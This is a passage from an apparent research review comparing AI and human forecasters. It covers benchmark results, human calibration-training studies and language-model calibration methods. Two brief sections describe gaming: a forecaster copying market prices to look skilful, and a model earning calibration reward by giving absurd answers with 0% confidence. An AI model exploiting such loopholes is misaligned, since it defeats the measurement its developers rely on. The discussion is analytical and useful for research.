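On those 57 questions the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's, with a 95% range from 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on other questions. The 0.005 difference between these margins is far smaller than the uncertainty in the human figure alone. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

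### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus, the forecasting site, compares people and AI systems on identical questions in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus chose for their records on the site, forecast about a third of the questions that the AI "bots" receive. In the spring of 2026 this gave 99 scored questions in common, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether the US government would be designating Anthropic a supply chain risk on May 1. (It was.)

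The professionals have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots have 90 minutes and can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the ten professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for ten top bots. It picks those bots by their scores on questions the professionals don't answer, so a bot can't get into the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison.

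For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the bots' probability and p is the professionals'. A score of zero means both gave the outcome the same probability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores for six seasons. The last column converts each average into the probability the bots would have given the true outcome when the professionals gave it 70%, if the gap were the same on every question.

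| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability where professionals say 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The summer gap has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that the professionals were better. Judging from that p-value, the data are compatible with a true lead of up to about six points for either side, but they clearly exclude a gap of 20 points.

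Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The professional team outscored the bot team on 64% of the spring questions, but the bot team tended to win by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a quantity and behind on the others, though Metaculus warns that the samples are too small to conclude much from this.

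People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with new topical questions every week. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026, with the summer round still running, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring round, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. The Cup is a weaker test than FutureEval because its entrants are self-selected and because luck can affect a ranking of many entrants more than a comparison of two teams.

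### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, answered the parity claim within about a week in *Not So Fast*. It objected that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Normally they discuss questions in teams and revise as news arrives. The Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teams beat individuals.

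The objection is fair when applied to ForecastBench. All the human forecasts date from one day, so the outcomes may be correlated, and a single surprise in late 2024 could have raised or lowered the baseline. The comparison also depends on the difficulty adjustment being right, because people and machines answered different questions, and the institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026 but appears not to have released any results by early December.

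Superforecasters in the LEAP survey also warned that because the benchmark tests many AI systems, one of them will pass the human score by chance given enough attempts.

Most of these complaints do not apply to FutureEval. Its professionals work as a team and forecast the same questions as the bots in the same week, and Metaculus selects the bots on separate questions. In July, Good Judgment noted that Metaculus's professionals had led "by a large margin" in the quarterly contests, but they no longer did in the spring and summer results, which Metaculus published in September and December. Good Judgment's remaining objection is that FutureEval's questions are all short-term, so near-parity on them is weak evidence about forecasts several years ahead. Good Judgment also reports that AI models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, where decision-makers choose the questions,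 though it calls this a small sample.

### Copying the market price

On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system could score well without forecasting anything. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by handing the price straight back, and compared this with the published results. These are the figures for market questions in August 2026:

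| Forecaster | Brier Index (higher is better) | Equivalent Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copies the price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the price, the baseline models did hardly better than someone who always says 50%. When given the price, they did far better, but still worse than if they had just repeated it. So nearly all of their apparent skill on these questions came from the crowd. These models lack the search tools and other aids that the best systems use, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a system like Cassi's.

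Dominus also tested 527 entries individually against the market. After correction for multiple testing, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. This overstates the market's advantage a little, because the comparison uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one the forecasters saw. About a quarter of the entries on the public leaderboard score higher than the older price.

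Cassi's system and the superforecasters come closest to demonstrably beating the fresher price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. That argument works for the superforecasters but is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had the best score on the same leaderboard.

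The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The comparison between people and machines is therefore fair, but it measures how much each adds to a crowd's forecast. Paleka and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report this improvement over the crowd, since anyone can match the crowd by copying its forecast.

Good Judgment cites a test by the Financial Times as evidence that AI systems cannot yet add much. The newspaper compared forecasts from an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system matched the market, and its written explanations show that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. The superforecasters did better, partly because they kept their forecast of a September 2025 rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low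 90s. However, the sample is tiny because the Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year, and forecasting 100% instead of 92% for an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.006. The test was also a backtest, although the newspaper took precautions against leaks.

FutureEval limits copying better than ForecastBench does, because it hides the professionals' forecasts and closes each question to bots after 90 minutes. But some of its questions also appear on the public Metaculus site, and bots that search the web may find a market on the same event or a similar one. The results therefore don't show how well AI systems would do on a question that no crowd has considered, which is the kind overseers usually face when they want to know what a new model will do.

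### Calibration by topic

Scores on both benchmarks combine calibration with discrimination, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) notes that ForecastBench focuses mainly on accuracy. Evidence on calibration alone comes from other sources and mostly concerns older models.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced a live benchmark, Prophet Arena, and reported small calibration errors for many models on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. Every model received the same news reports and market prices, so a model that copied well-calibrated prices would be well calibrated too.

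The structure of the questions also makes calibration easier. The 1,367 events contained 72,136 yes-or-no markets, about 53 per event. An event such as "Who will win the NBA championship?" has one market for each team, and all but one resolve no. A model can therefore look calibrated by giving every team a small chance. Yang and colleagues did find that when outcomes were close, the models absorbed new information more slowly than the market did.

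Calibration error by topic is the subject of Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*. They asked four models 150 questions from prediction markets about events in the first seven months of 2025, with 25 questions on each of six topics. The models answered once from memory and once with up to ten news extracts from before the question's creation date. (This was a backtest, and the news search did return some later articles, which Karkar and Chopra removed.) For two of the models, the calibration errors in percentage points were:

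| Topic | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with news | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 9 | 16 | 12 | 21 |
| Politics | 17 | 12 | 25 | 26 |
| Finance | 20 | 14 | 31 | 30 |
| Entertainment | 20 | 25 | 18 | 19 |
| Technology | 23 | 30 | 27 | 36 |
| Sports | 26 | 25 | 33 | 19 |

Without news, both models were best calibrated on geopolitics and worst on sports. With news, both were worst on technology. But the topics differ in difficulty. All four models got at least 84% of the geopolitical questions right from memory, which suggests that many of those questions had fairly obvious answers.

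Much of the variation could also be chance. If 25 questions fall into five groups of five, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show an average gap of about 15 points. Only the larger figures in the table are clear signs of miscalibration, and the differences between neighbouring topics mean little.

The results for a third model, GPT-4.1, cannot be right. It answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had been on the same side of 50% as its answers, its score could not have exceeded 0.34, because each correct answer would have added at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1 before averaging. The likely cause is the answer format, in which models gave a "yes" or "no" and then a confidence between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, a "no" is followed by 0.34, apparently the probability of "yes", while in another a "no"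 is followed by 0.85, the probability of "no". Scoring both numbers as the probability of "yes" would give a confident, correct "no" a very bad score. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 may have been affected less, since their scores are plausible.

News articles misled the models in some cases. Without them, one model predicted with 85% confidence that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, citing precedent and the slowness of policy. After reading headlines that such a rise was likely, it predicted with 65% confidence that they would. The tariffs did not go that high. Another model misread "MATS applications", which meant an academic programme, as a reference to the Mid-America Trucking Show, because most of the articles it received were about trucks. Forecasts of events with little precedent may be especially prone to the first kind of error, since a forecaster has few past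 cases to weigh against excited reporting.

### Conditional questions

Decisions usually depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely an accident is if a company releases a model now and how likely if it waits six months. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around November 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand the conditional questions.

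Nobody has yet published a measurement of how much AI systems have improved at conditional forecasting. Experts at the institute told Alexander that they expected it to improve gradually as models become more capable. They thought AI systems were still worse at it than top superforecasters, and they would not guess whether the systems were better than an average smart person. They are preparing a new benchmark, with results due in a few months.

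Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that the company's system jointly estimates the probability of an outcome if a condition holds and if it doesn't, so that the two estimates stay consistent. This consistency is useful, but both estimates can still be wrong.

Live tests of conditional forecasts require many questions, because researchers can score a forecast only if its condition occurs. If each condition has a 5% chance of occurring, researchers need 20 questions on average to get one they can score. The decisions that overseers would most like to compare may include some that nobody will ever take, and forecasts conditional on those decisions can't be scored.

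A well-calibrated conditional forecast may not show whether the condition causes the outcome. In Alexander's example, a forecaster might correctly predict that the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election, but only because a weak economy helps the opposition win and then continues. Voting for the Democrats would not have hurt the economy. Likewise, accidents might be rarer after companies delay a release only because cautious companies are the ones that delay. A forecaster can try to correct for this by adding the common cause to the condition, for example by forecasting how the economy will do after each party's victory given the same initial state of the economy. An AI system could work through the hundreds of combinations that several such causes create, but Alexander knows of no study of how well that works. The institute plans to try it first in a simulated world.

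### Novelty as an untested variable

No published study appears to split AI forecasts by how many precedents each question had. ForecastBench comes closest, by separating dataset questions from market questions. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026 and on market questions about two months later. This delay fits the idea that novelty makes forecasting harder for AI systems, but it could have other causes, because the two kinds of question also differ in their sources, their scoring and whether a crowd's forecast is available.

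Dominus sorted the market questions by how uncertain the market was. Relative to the market price, the average forecaster did best on questions priced near 50% and worst on those priced near 0% or 100%. However, uncertainty is not the same as novelty. A football match between equal teams is uncertain but has thousands of precedents, and a first-of-its-kind disaster may be priced at 1%.

Alexander says the main open question is how AI forecasters' success decays on less traditional kinds of question. Their errors about AI progress are one sign that it does decay, but human forecasters made the same errors.

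Researchers could use existing data to start testing whether AI forecasters are less well calibrated on questions without close precedents. ForecastBench's public files contain more than 3,000 resolved market questions and the forecasts of hundreds of systems. Raters who didn't know the outcomes could grade each question by how close its nearest precedents were, and the researchers could then draw a calibration curve for each grade. If one question in twenty had no close precedent, there would be about 160 such questions. That would be enough to reveal a large loss of calibration if the outcomes were reasonably independent, but far too few to test forecasts of 1% or less.

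## Training experiments with people

Another way to test whether calibration carries over to unfamiliar questions is to improve it on one kind of question and then measure it on another. Psychologists have done this with calibration training, in which people practise matching their stated confidence to their accuracy and receive feedback. Transfer is the part of the improvement that also appears in a domain they did not practise.

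### Early experiments on transfer

*Realism of confidence judgments* (Adams and Adams, 1961) sets out a way to measure calibration in tasks as different as perception, recall and physical skill. Adams and Adams trained people on a series of tasks and then tested them on a new one. Calibration improved on the new task too, but less than on the practised tasks.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, ran a much more intensive programme. In each of 11 sessions, participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions by choosing between two answers and stating the probability that their choice was right. After each session, an experimenter spent five to ten minutes reviewing their calibration curve and scores with them. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only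 three sessions produced the same pattern.

The training transferred modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not explain why.

Learning this fast suggests that people may have picked up a simple rule, such as saying 75% whenever they feel like saying 90%. Such a rule would help only on tasks where people are overconfident by a similar amount. Two years later Kadane and Lichtenstein speculated that efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

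If calibration were a stable trait, a person's calibration in one domain would predict their calibration in another, even without training. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, gave 117 students 46 factual questions and 46 questions about two people who had addressed their class a few days earlier, such as the color of a speaker's shirt. The students were overconfident by 16 percentage points on the facts and 19 on what they had witnessed. The correlation between a student's overconfidence on the two sets was 0.34, so one explains only about 12% of the variation in the other. In a second experiment, with 96 students, the correlation was 0.17.

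That second experiment also tested whether feedback on one task helps with another. Bornstein and Zickafoose told some students how overconfident they had been on factual questions, then asked them about a film clip. The feedback lowered their confidence but improved neither calibration nor discrimination.

### From general knowledge to petroleum engineering

Companies would like to give all their specialists the same general calibration course. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested whether general training also improves calibration on specialist questions. They asked 54 current and recent petroleum students in Adelaide for ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right answer. The first 30 questions were general knowledge, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. About half of the students then received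 a document that showed how overconfident they had been and advised them to give wider ranges. Everyone then answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum engineering, such as how many times stiffer a hard sandstone is than coal.

Before the feedback, 42% of the trained group's ranges contained the true answer. Afterward, 59% did on general knowledge questions, but only 50% did on petroleum engineering questions. The untrained students' ranges contained the answer about half the time on all three tests, so the training gave no visible advantage on petroleum questions.

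However, the trained group scored 50% on petroleum, significantly better than the 42% it had started with, which suggests that about half the gain transferred. The group had started slightly behind the untrained group and finished level with it, as would happen with partial transfer, but a starting gap of that size could easily be chance. The study was also small. Even the full effect on general knowledge was only just significant when compared with the untrained group (p = 0.033), so an effect half that size would probably have gone undetected. Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that any transfer was incomplete.

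The study has other weaknesses. Two students in the trained group failed a quiz on the feedback, and the researchers moved them to the untrained group, which left only students who had understood the lesson in the trained group. Also, 31 of the 54 students had already taken a course that taught calibration, including 72% of the untrained group but only 40% of the trained group. This imbalance may not have mattered much, because students who had taken the course were no better calibrated than the rest. But that is discouraging, since it suggests that the course never improved their calibration or that the improvement had worn off.

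Babadimas and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to "recognition failure", meaning that people who have learned to solve one problem often don't notice that a different-looking problem has the same structure. A petroleum student may treat the Nile question as a guess and the sandstone question as professional knowledge, and so never think of applying the lesson about guesses to the sandstone question. Earlier research on analogies suggests that it would help to train people on several different tasks or to tell them that the lesson applies. Adams and Adams had used several tasks and found some transfer.

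The experiment did not test this explanation directly. A student might recognize that the lesson applied but not know how much to widen a range about sandstone. Babadimas and colleagues propose adding an explicit reminder in a future study, which would help students who didn't recognize that the lesson applied, but not those who didn't know how much to widen their ranges. Unprecedented events would presumably present both problems, because they look unlike any training question and there is no record to show how large the correction should be.

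### Separate training for calibration and discrimination

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested whether training in one of these skills improves the other. They showed 84 psychology students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. After 100 slides, one group spent a few minutes with an experimenter discussing their own calibration curves. Another group heard a 30-minute lecture on the art of each period, and a third did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides, half hard and half easy.

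The table shows each group's results before and after training. Overconfidence is in percentage points, and resolution is the measure of discrimination from Murphy's formula.

| | Calibration feedback | Art lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Resolution, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
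| Resolution, easy slides | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Feedback on calibration reduced overconfidence, mainly because students used 0% and 100% less often, but it did not improve discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination, at least on hard slides, but did not reduce overconfidence. On easy slides it increased overconfidence, because the share of correct answers rose by 7 points while average confidence rose by 14. The students knew they had learned something but had no feedback on how much.

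The evidence for the lecture's effect on hard slides is strong. The evidence for the feedback's effect is weaker, because the untrained group also improved a little. The difference between the feedback and untrained groups was borderline significant for hard slides (p = 0.05) and could be due to chance for easy ones (p = 0.21).

Other experiments found that calibration and discrimination respond to different training. Stone and Opel describe a 1992 study by Benson and Önkal in which people forecast football games. Feedback on calibration improved calibration but not discrimination, and feedback on discrimination improved neither, presumably because people can't learn from a low score what to look for in a football team. In 1994, Baranski and Petrusic found that telling people after each difficult perceptual judgment whether it was correct improved discrimination but not calibration.

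Stone and Opel think this may explain why doctors and clinical psychologists are often poorly calibrated. Their courses teach the signs of an illness but rarely how to turn those signs into a probability, whereas meteorologists learn both skills for weather. Overseers who study how AI systems work might likewise become better at telling which systems are dangerous but, without feedback on their judgments, also become more overconfident in them.

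### Training that lowers confidence everywhere

A person who has learned to judge their own accuracy should become less confident where they were overconfident and more confident where they were underconfident. Most experiments can't test for both changes because their participants start out overconfident. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) could, because 70 Canadian analysts happened to be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another.

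The analysts took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours, with feedback after each of six general-knowledge tests. It teaches a technique called the "equivalent bet", in which someone who says they are 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between $1,000 if the answer is right and a spin of a wheel that pays $1,000 with 80% probability. If they prefer the wheel, they are less than 80% sure and should lower their estimate. The course also teaches people to imagine that their answer was wrong and think of reasons why.

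Before and after the course, the analysts answered two kinds of questions about city populations. For some, they gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the answer. For others, they judged whether a statement was true, such as that New York had more people than Tokyo, and said how sure they were. On the ranges, they were heavily overconfident before the course and much less so afterwards. On the true-or-false questions, they were underconfident before the course and became more so afterwards. They got 80% of these right before the course and 76% after it, so their confidence must have fallen by more than 4 points.

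Averaged over both tasks, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. After the course, their remaining overconfidence on one task cancelled out their underconfidence on the other, so the average makes them look better calibrated than they were.

Analysts' improvement on one task had about zero correlation with their improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly made people less confident and did not improve their ability to judge how much they knew. The course materials encourage lower confidence, with frequent warnings about overconfidence and few about underconfidence. The experiment had no untrained group, so repeating the test may have had some effect. But the results don't fit recognition failure well, because the analysts applied the lesson to both tasks, including one where it was wrong.

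Mandel and Barnes found that Canadian intelligence analysts' forecasts were already too cautious. A course that corrected overconfidence on quizzes could make such forecasts worse.

People can also adopt a level of confidence by seeing how confident someone else is. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type of cell associated with cancer. They first practised with correct answers, then saw an AI system's predictions after each of their own judgments, and finally worked without help. The AI system was right about 94% of the time, but its original probabilities were too cautious. One group saw these probabilities, another saw corrected, more extreme ones, and a third saw only the predicted cell type.

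Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its average reliability term, where lower is better, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' averages hardly changed. Seeing probabilities from a well-calibrated AI system did not help, because the novices were right only about 70% of the time and already gave too many answers near 0% or 100%.

The cautious group did not gain more in accuracy or discrimination than the others, and a further analysis found no sign that its members had learned which cells deserved more confidence. They seem to have copied the AI system's general caution, which suited them because they knew so little. Underconfident experts would presumably have become worse calibrated. The experiment tested people in the same session and on the same kind of image, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts or transfers.

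Some training doesn't improve calibration even on the questions people practise. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) asked 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another which of two cities was larger and how sure they were. One group learned after each answer whether it was right. Another also received a score for each answer and, after each block of questions, a report on their overall over- or underconfidence. Neither group's calibration improved.

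The score came from a modified logarithmic rule. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) proposed the rule for an online training app, to make feedback easier to understand. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants also received scores, but an experimenter explained them in person. That explanation may be why their training worked, though the two studies differ in other ways too. In Martin and Mandel's experiments, people who were more willing to look for evidence against their own views were better calibrated throughout, but they did not learn more from the feedback.

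Training that only lowers confidence will still usually help if most people are overconfident about most things. It would have helped with several of the novel events described earlier, since experts' ranges for COVID-19 were too narrow and forecasters gave very low probabilities to AI achievements that happened soon afterwards. But it can backfire when low probabilities are correct. For example, an overseer who checks every action with more than a 1% chance of harm will make many unnecessary checks after learning to say 3% where 0.5% was right.

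### Field trials

The best evidence that training helps with real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports its results over four years of forecasting tournaments. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. The training took less than an hour and covered base rates, averaging independent estimates, updating on new evidence, common biases, and the difference between calibration and discrimination. Later versions added advice on political analysis.

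These are the average Brier scores, halved to match the modern scale:

| Year | Untrained (number of people) | Trained (number of people) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 (152) | 0.19 (232, in two versions of the training) | 10% and 11% |
| 2 | 0.195 (194) | 0.17 (205) | 12% |
| 3 | 0.17 (116) | 0.16 (97) | 6% |
| 4 | 0.19 (131) | 0.175 (102) | 7% |

The difference was statistically significant every year and lasted through tournaments of eight to ten months, which is impressive for such a short course. But many people came back and stayed in the same group, so the four years are not independent trials. Chang and colleagues also left out anyone who forecast on 30 or fewer questions in a year. If the training made some people more likely to drop out, the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

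Comparing newcomers avoids the first problem. In Chang and colleagues' figures, newcomers with training did better than those without it by 10% in the second year, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth, but none of these differences was significant on its own. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analyses newcomers from the same three years, 214 with training and 199 without, and also finds no significant effect on accuracy. The training did change how people explained their forecasts, in the ways it was meant to. The gains in all three years suggest that training does improve newcomers' accuracy, but by less than the headline figures.

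Most of the gain probably came from better discrimination, and only a small part from better calibration. Moore and colleagues had found that untrained volunteers who worked alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points. If that gap were the same at every probability, removing it would lower the Brier score by 0.043², or about 0.002. The training lowered it by 0.01 to 0.025. Calibration may have contributed more than this estimate, because real gaps vary and the volunteers were much more overconfident when they claimed certainty. A larger role for discrimination fits Stone and Opel's results, since the project taught people how to find relevant evidence as well as how to express confidence.

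Training in comparison classes, the project's name for reference classes, seems to have mattered more than the rest of the training. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in a forecast, and forecasts based on comparison classes were clearly more accurate than others. The principle closest to unprecedented events was "wildcards, accidents, and black swans". Forecasters ticked it for 400 of their explanations, and Chang and colleagues found no link between its use and accuracy.

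Forecasters chose which principles to use, so this doesn't prove that looking for comparison classes made them more accurate. Questions with obvious comparison classes may just be easier. Either way, the result suggests that the training may transfer poorly to unprecedented events, because looking for comparison classes, the principle with the best record, is the hardest to apply to them.

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) comes closer to testing transfer directly. In the study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Some had used an app that gave generic calibration training unrelated to football. The more challenging version of the app took under 30 minutes and modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores.

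The students therefore applied a general lesson to real events in a particular field, which Babadimas and colleagues' students did only partly, if at all. Gruetzemacher and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing students with similar characteristics, and they call the result a proof of concept because the effect was small and no earlier study had found anything like it. College football games are also far from unprecedented, since teams play every week and their records are public.

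### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have trained people on questions with known answers and then tested them on events with no close precedent. Published trials have tested people on trivia, city populations, artworks, blood cells and football. *Automated calibration training for forecasters* (Stone, Luu and colleagues, 2023) used baseball. The Good Judgment Project's questions were harder, but typical ones still had close analogues.

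Chang and colleagues wanted future work to find out which parts of the training help with which kinds of problem. The project's records could provide a first answer if raters graded its old questions by novelty, as they could ForecastBench's. If the trained group's advantage shrank steadily as precedents became scarcer, the training would be unlikely to help much with events that have none.

A new trial would have to distinguish skill from general caution, which is difficult with few events. Suppose untrained forecasters give each of 20 unprecedented events a 10% chance, and training raises this to 20%. If four of the events happen, the trained group does better, with a Brier score of 0.16 against 0.17 (lower is better). If only one happens, the trained group does worse, with 0.07 against 0.05. Neither group distinguishes the events that happen from those that don't, so the result depends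 entirely on how many happen.

Researchers could reduce this problem by using events from several unrelated fields and years. They could also include questions on which people are usually underconfident, as Kelly and Mandel did unintentionally. Forecasters who had only become more cautious would do worse on those questions, while forecasters who had become better judges of their own knowledge would do better both on those and on questions where people are usually overconfident. Such experiments are slow and expensive with people, but much easier with language models, which can answer thousands of questions before and after training.

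## Training experiments with language models

In 2026 several groups improved language models' calibration on one kind of question and then tested the models' calibration on another kind.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it to say so, for example by ending the answer with "80% confident". Researchers call this verbalized confidence, and it is usually too high. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,953 answers to hard questions and found that the stated confidence had a calibration error of 30 percentage points.

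Another way to measure a model's confidence is to use token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. But this measures how likely the model was to use those exact words, so "Paris" and "It is Paris" have different probabilities even though they are the same answer. In a common variant, researchers show the model its finished answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

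Researchers can also ask a model the same question five or ten times and see how often its answers agree in meaning. This takes five to ten times as much computation, and a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time.

Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small program that uses the numbers a model computes internally while writing an answer to predict whether the answer is right. The probe learns from answers that people or programs have marked right or wrong. Researchers can't see the internal numbers of most commercial models, so some train a separate model that reads only the question and the answer.

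All these methods except the trained probe measure something about the model's behavior and assume that it correlates with being right. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption is fragile. It compares ten measures using AUROC, a standard measure of discrimination. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, one measure had an AUROC of 0.75 for one model and 0.18 for another, so the second model's wrong answers usually got higher confidence scores than its correct ones.

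Srey and colleagues also prove a limit on discrimination:

|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √( I / (2c(1 − c)) )

Here c is the share of answers that are correct, and I is the mutual information between the score and correctness, which is how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. If half the answers are correct and knowing the score removes 1.4% of that uncertainty, AUROC is at most 0.64.

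### Rescaling and training

One way to improve a model's calibration without retraining it is to adjust the probabilities it gives. The usual method, Platt scaling, raises the stated odds to a power and multiplies the result by a constant. Researchers choose both values to fit questions whose answers they know. Suppose events a model puts at 20% happen half the time. Its odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 4 gives even odds. The same correction turns 50% into 80%.

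Platt scaling normally keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot improve discrimination. When Hayes and colleagues applied it to stated confidence, the calibration error fell from 30 points to 3, but AUROC stayed at 0.61.

The other way is to train the model with a proper scoring rule. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a program gives each one a reward, and the training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The reward can be

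1 − (p − y)²

where p is the probability the model states and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. This is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

The Brier score is proper, so this reward also favors honest probabilities. If statements like this one are true with probability q, averaging the rewards for true and false statements gives

q × [1 − (p − 1)²] + (1 − q) × [1 − p²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

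Only the last term depends on p, and this penalty is zero when p equals q. If q is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.79 on average, one of 50% scores 0.75 and one of 100% scores 0.70.

In practice, q is the share of true statements among those that the model cannot tell apart. A model that cannot tell any statements apart scores highest by always stating the overall share of true statements, so it can become calibrated on the training questions by learning that single number.

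A model that also chooses the answer it is judging could earn the maximum calibration reward by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. If the answer has probability q of being correct, an honest model's expected reward is 1 − q(1 − q), which is as high when q is 0 as when it is 1. Developers therefore add a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The expected total is then 1 + q², which is highest when the answer is most likely to be right. This combination is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

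Developers often train models on mathematics by rewarding only correct answers, which does not encourage honest statements of confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) this way and tested it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its calibration error rose from 42 points to 61. The trained model got 39% of the answers right, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence nearly every time.

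### EDB-Bio

The most detailed test of transfer appeared in October 2026. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a benchmark called EDB-Bio from published experiments. A model reads a hypothesis and up to 16 results, some from closely related experiments and some irrelevant. It then gives the probability that a further experiment supports the hypothesis. The researchers already have the result of that experiment but do not show it. There are three domains:

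- Tahoe, on whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell
- DepMap, on whether a type of cancer cell needs a particular gene to grow
- GWAS, on whether a genetic variant goes with a higher or lower value of some trait

One Tahoe case asks whether encorafenib, a melanoma drug, raises the activity of a certain gene in stomach cancer cells. The evidence includes an experiment in which the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cancer cells and another in which it raised the activity in skin cancer cells. (In the stomach cells it went up.)

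Each domain has 32,000 training cases and 2,000 test cases. Igoe and colleagues selected them so that half the hypotheses in each domain are true. These are the averages over the three domains:

| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error, in points (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3, untrained | 0.334 | 31 | 0.661 |
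| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 26 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 24 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, states a probability | 0.193 | 3 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 7 | 0.820 |

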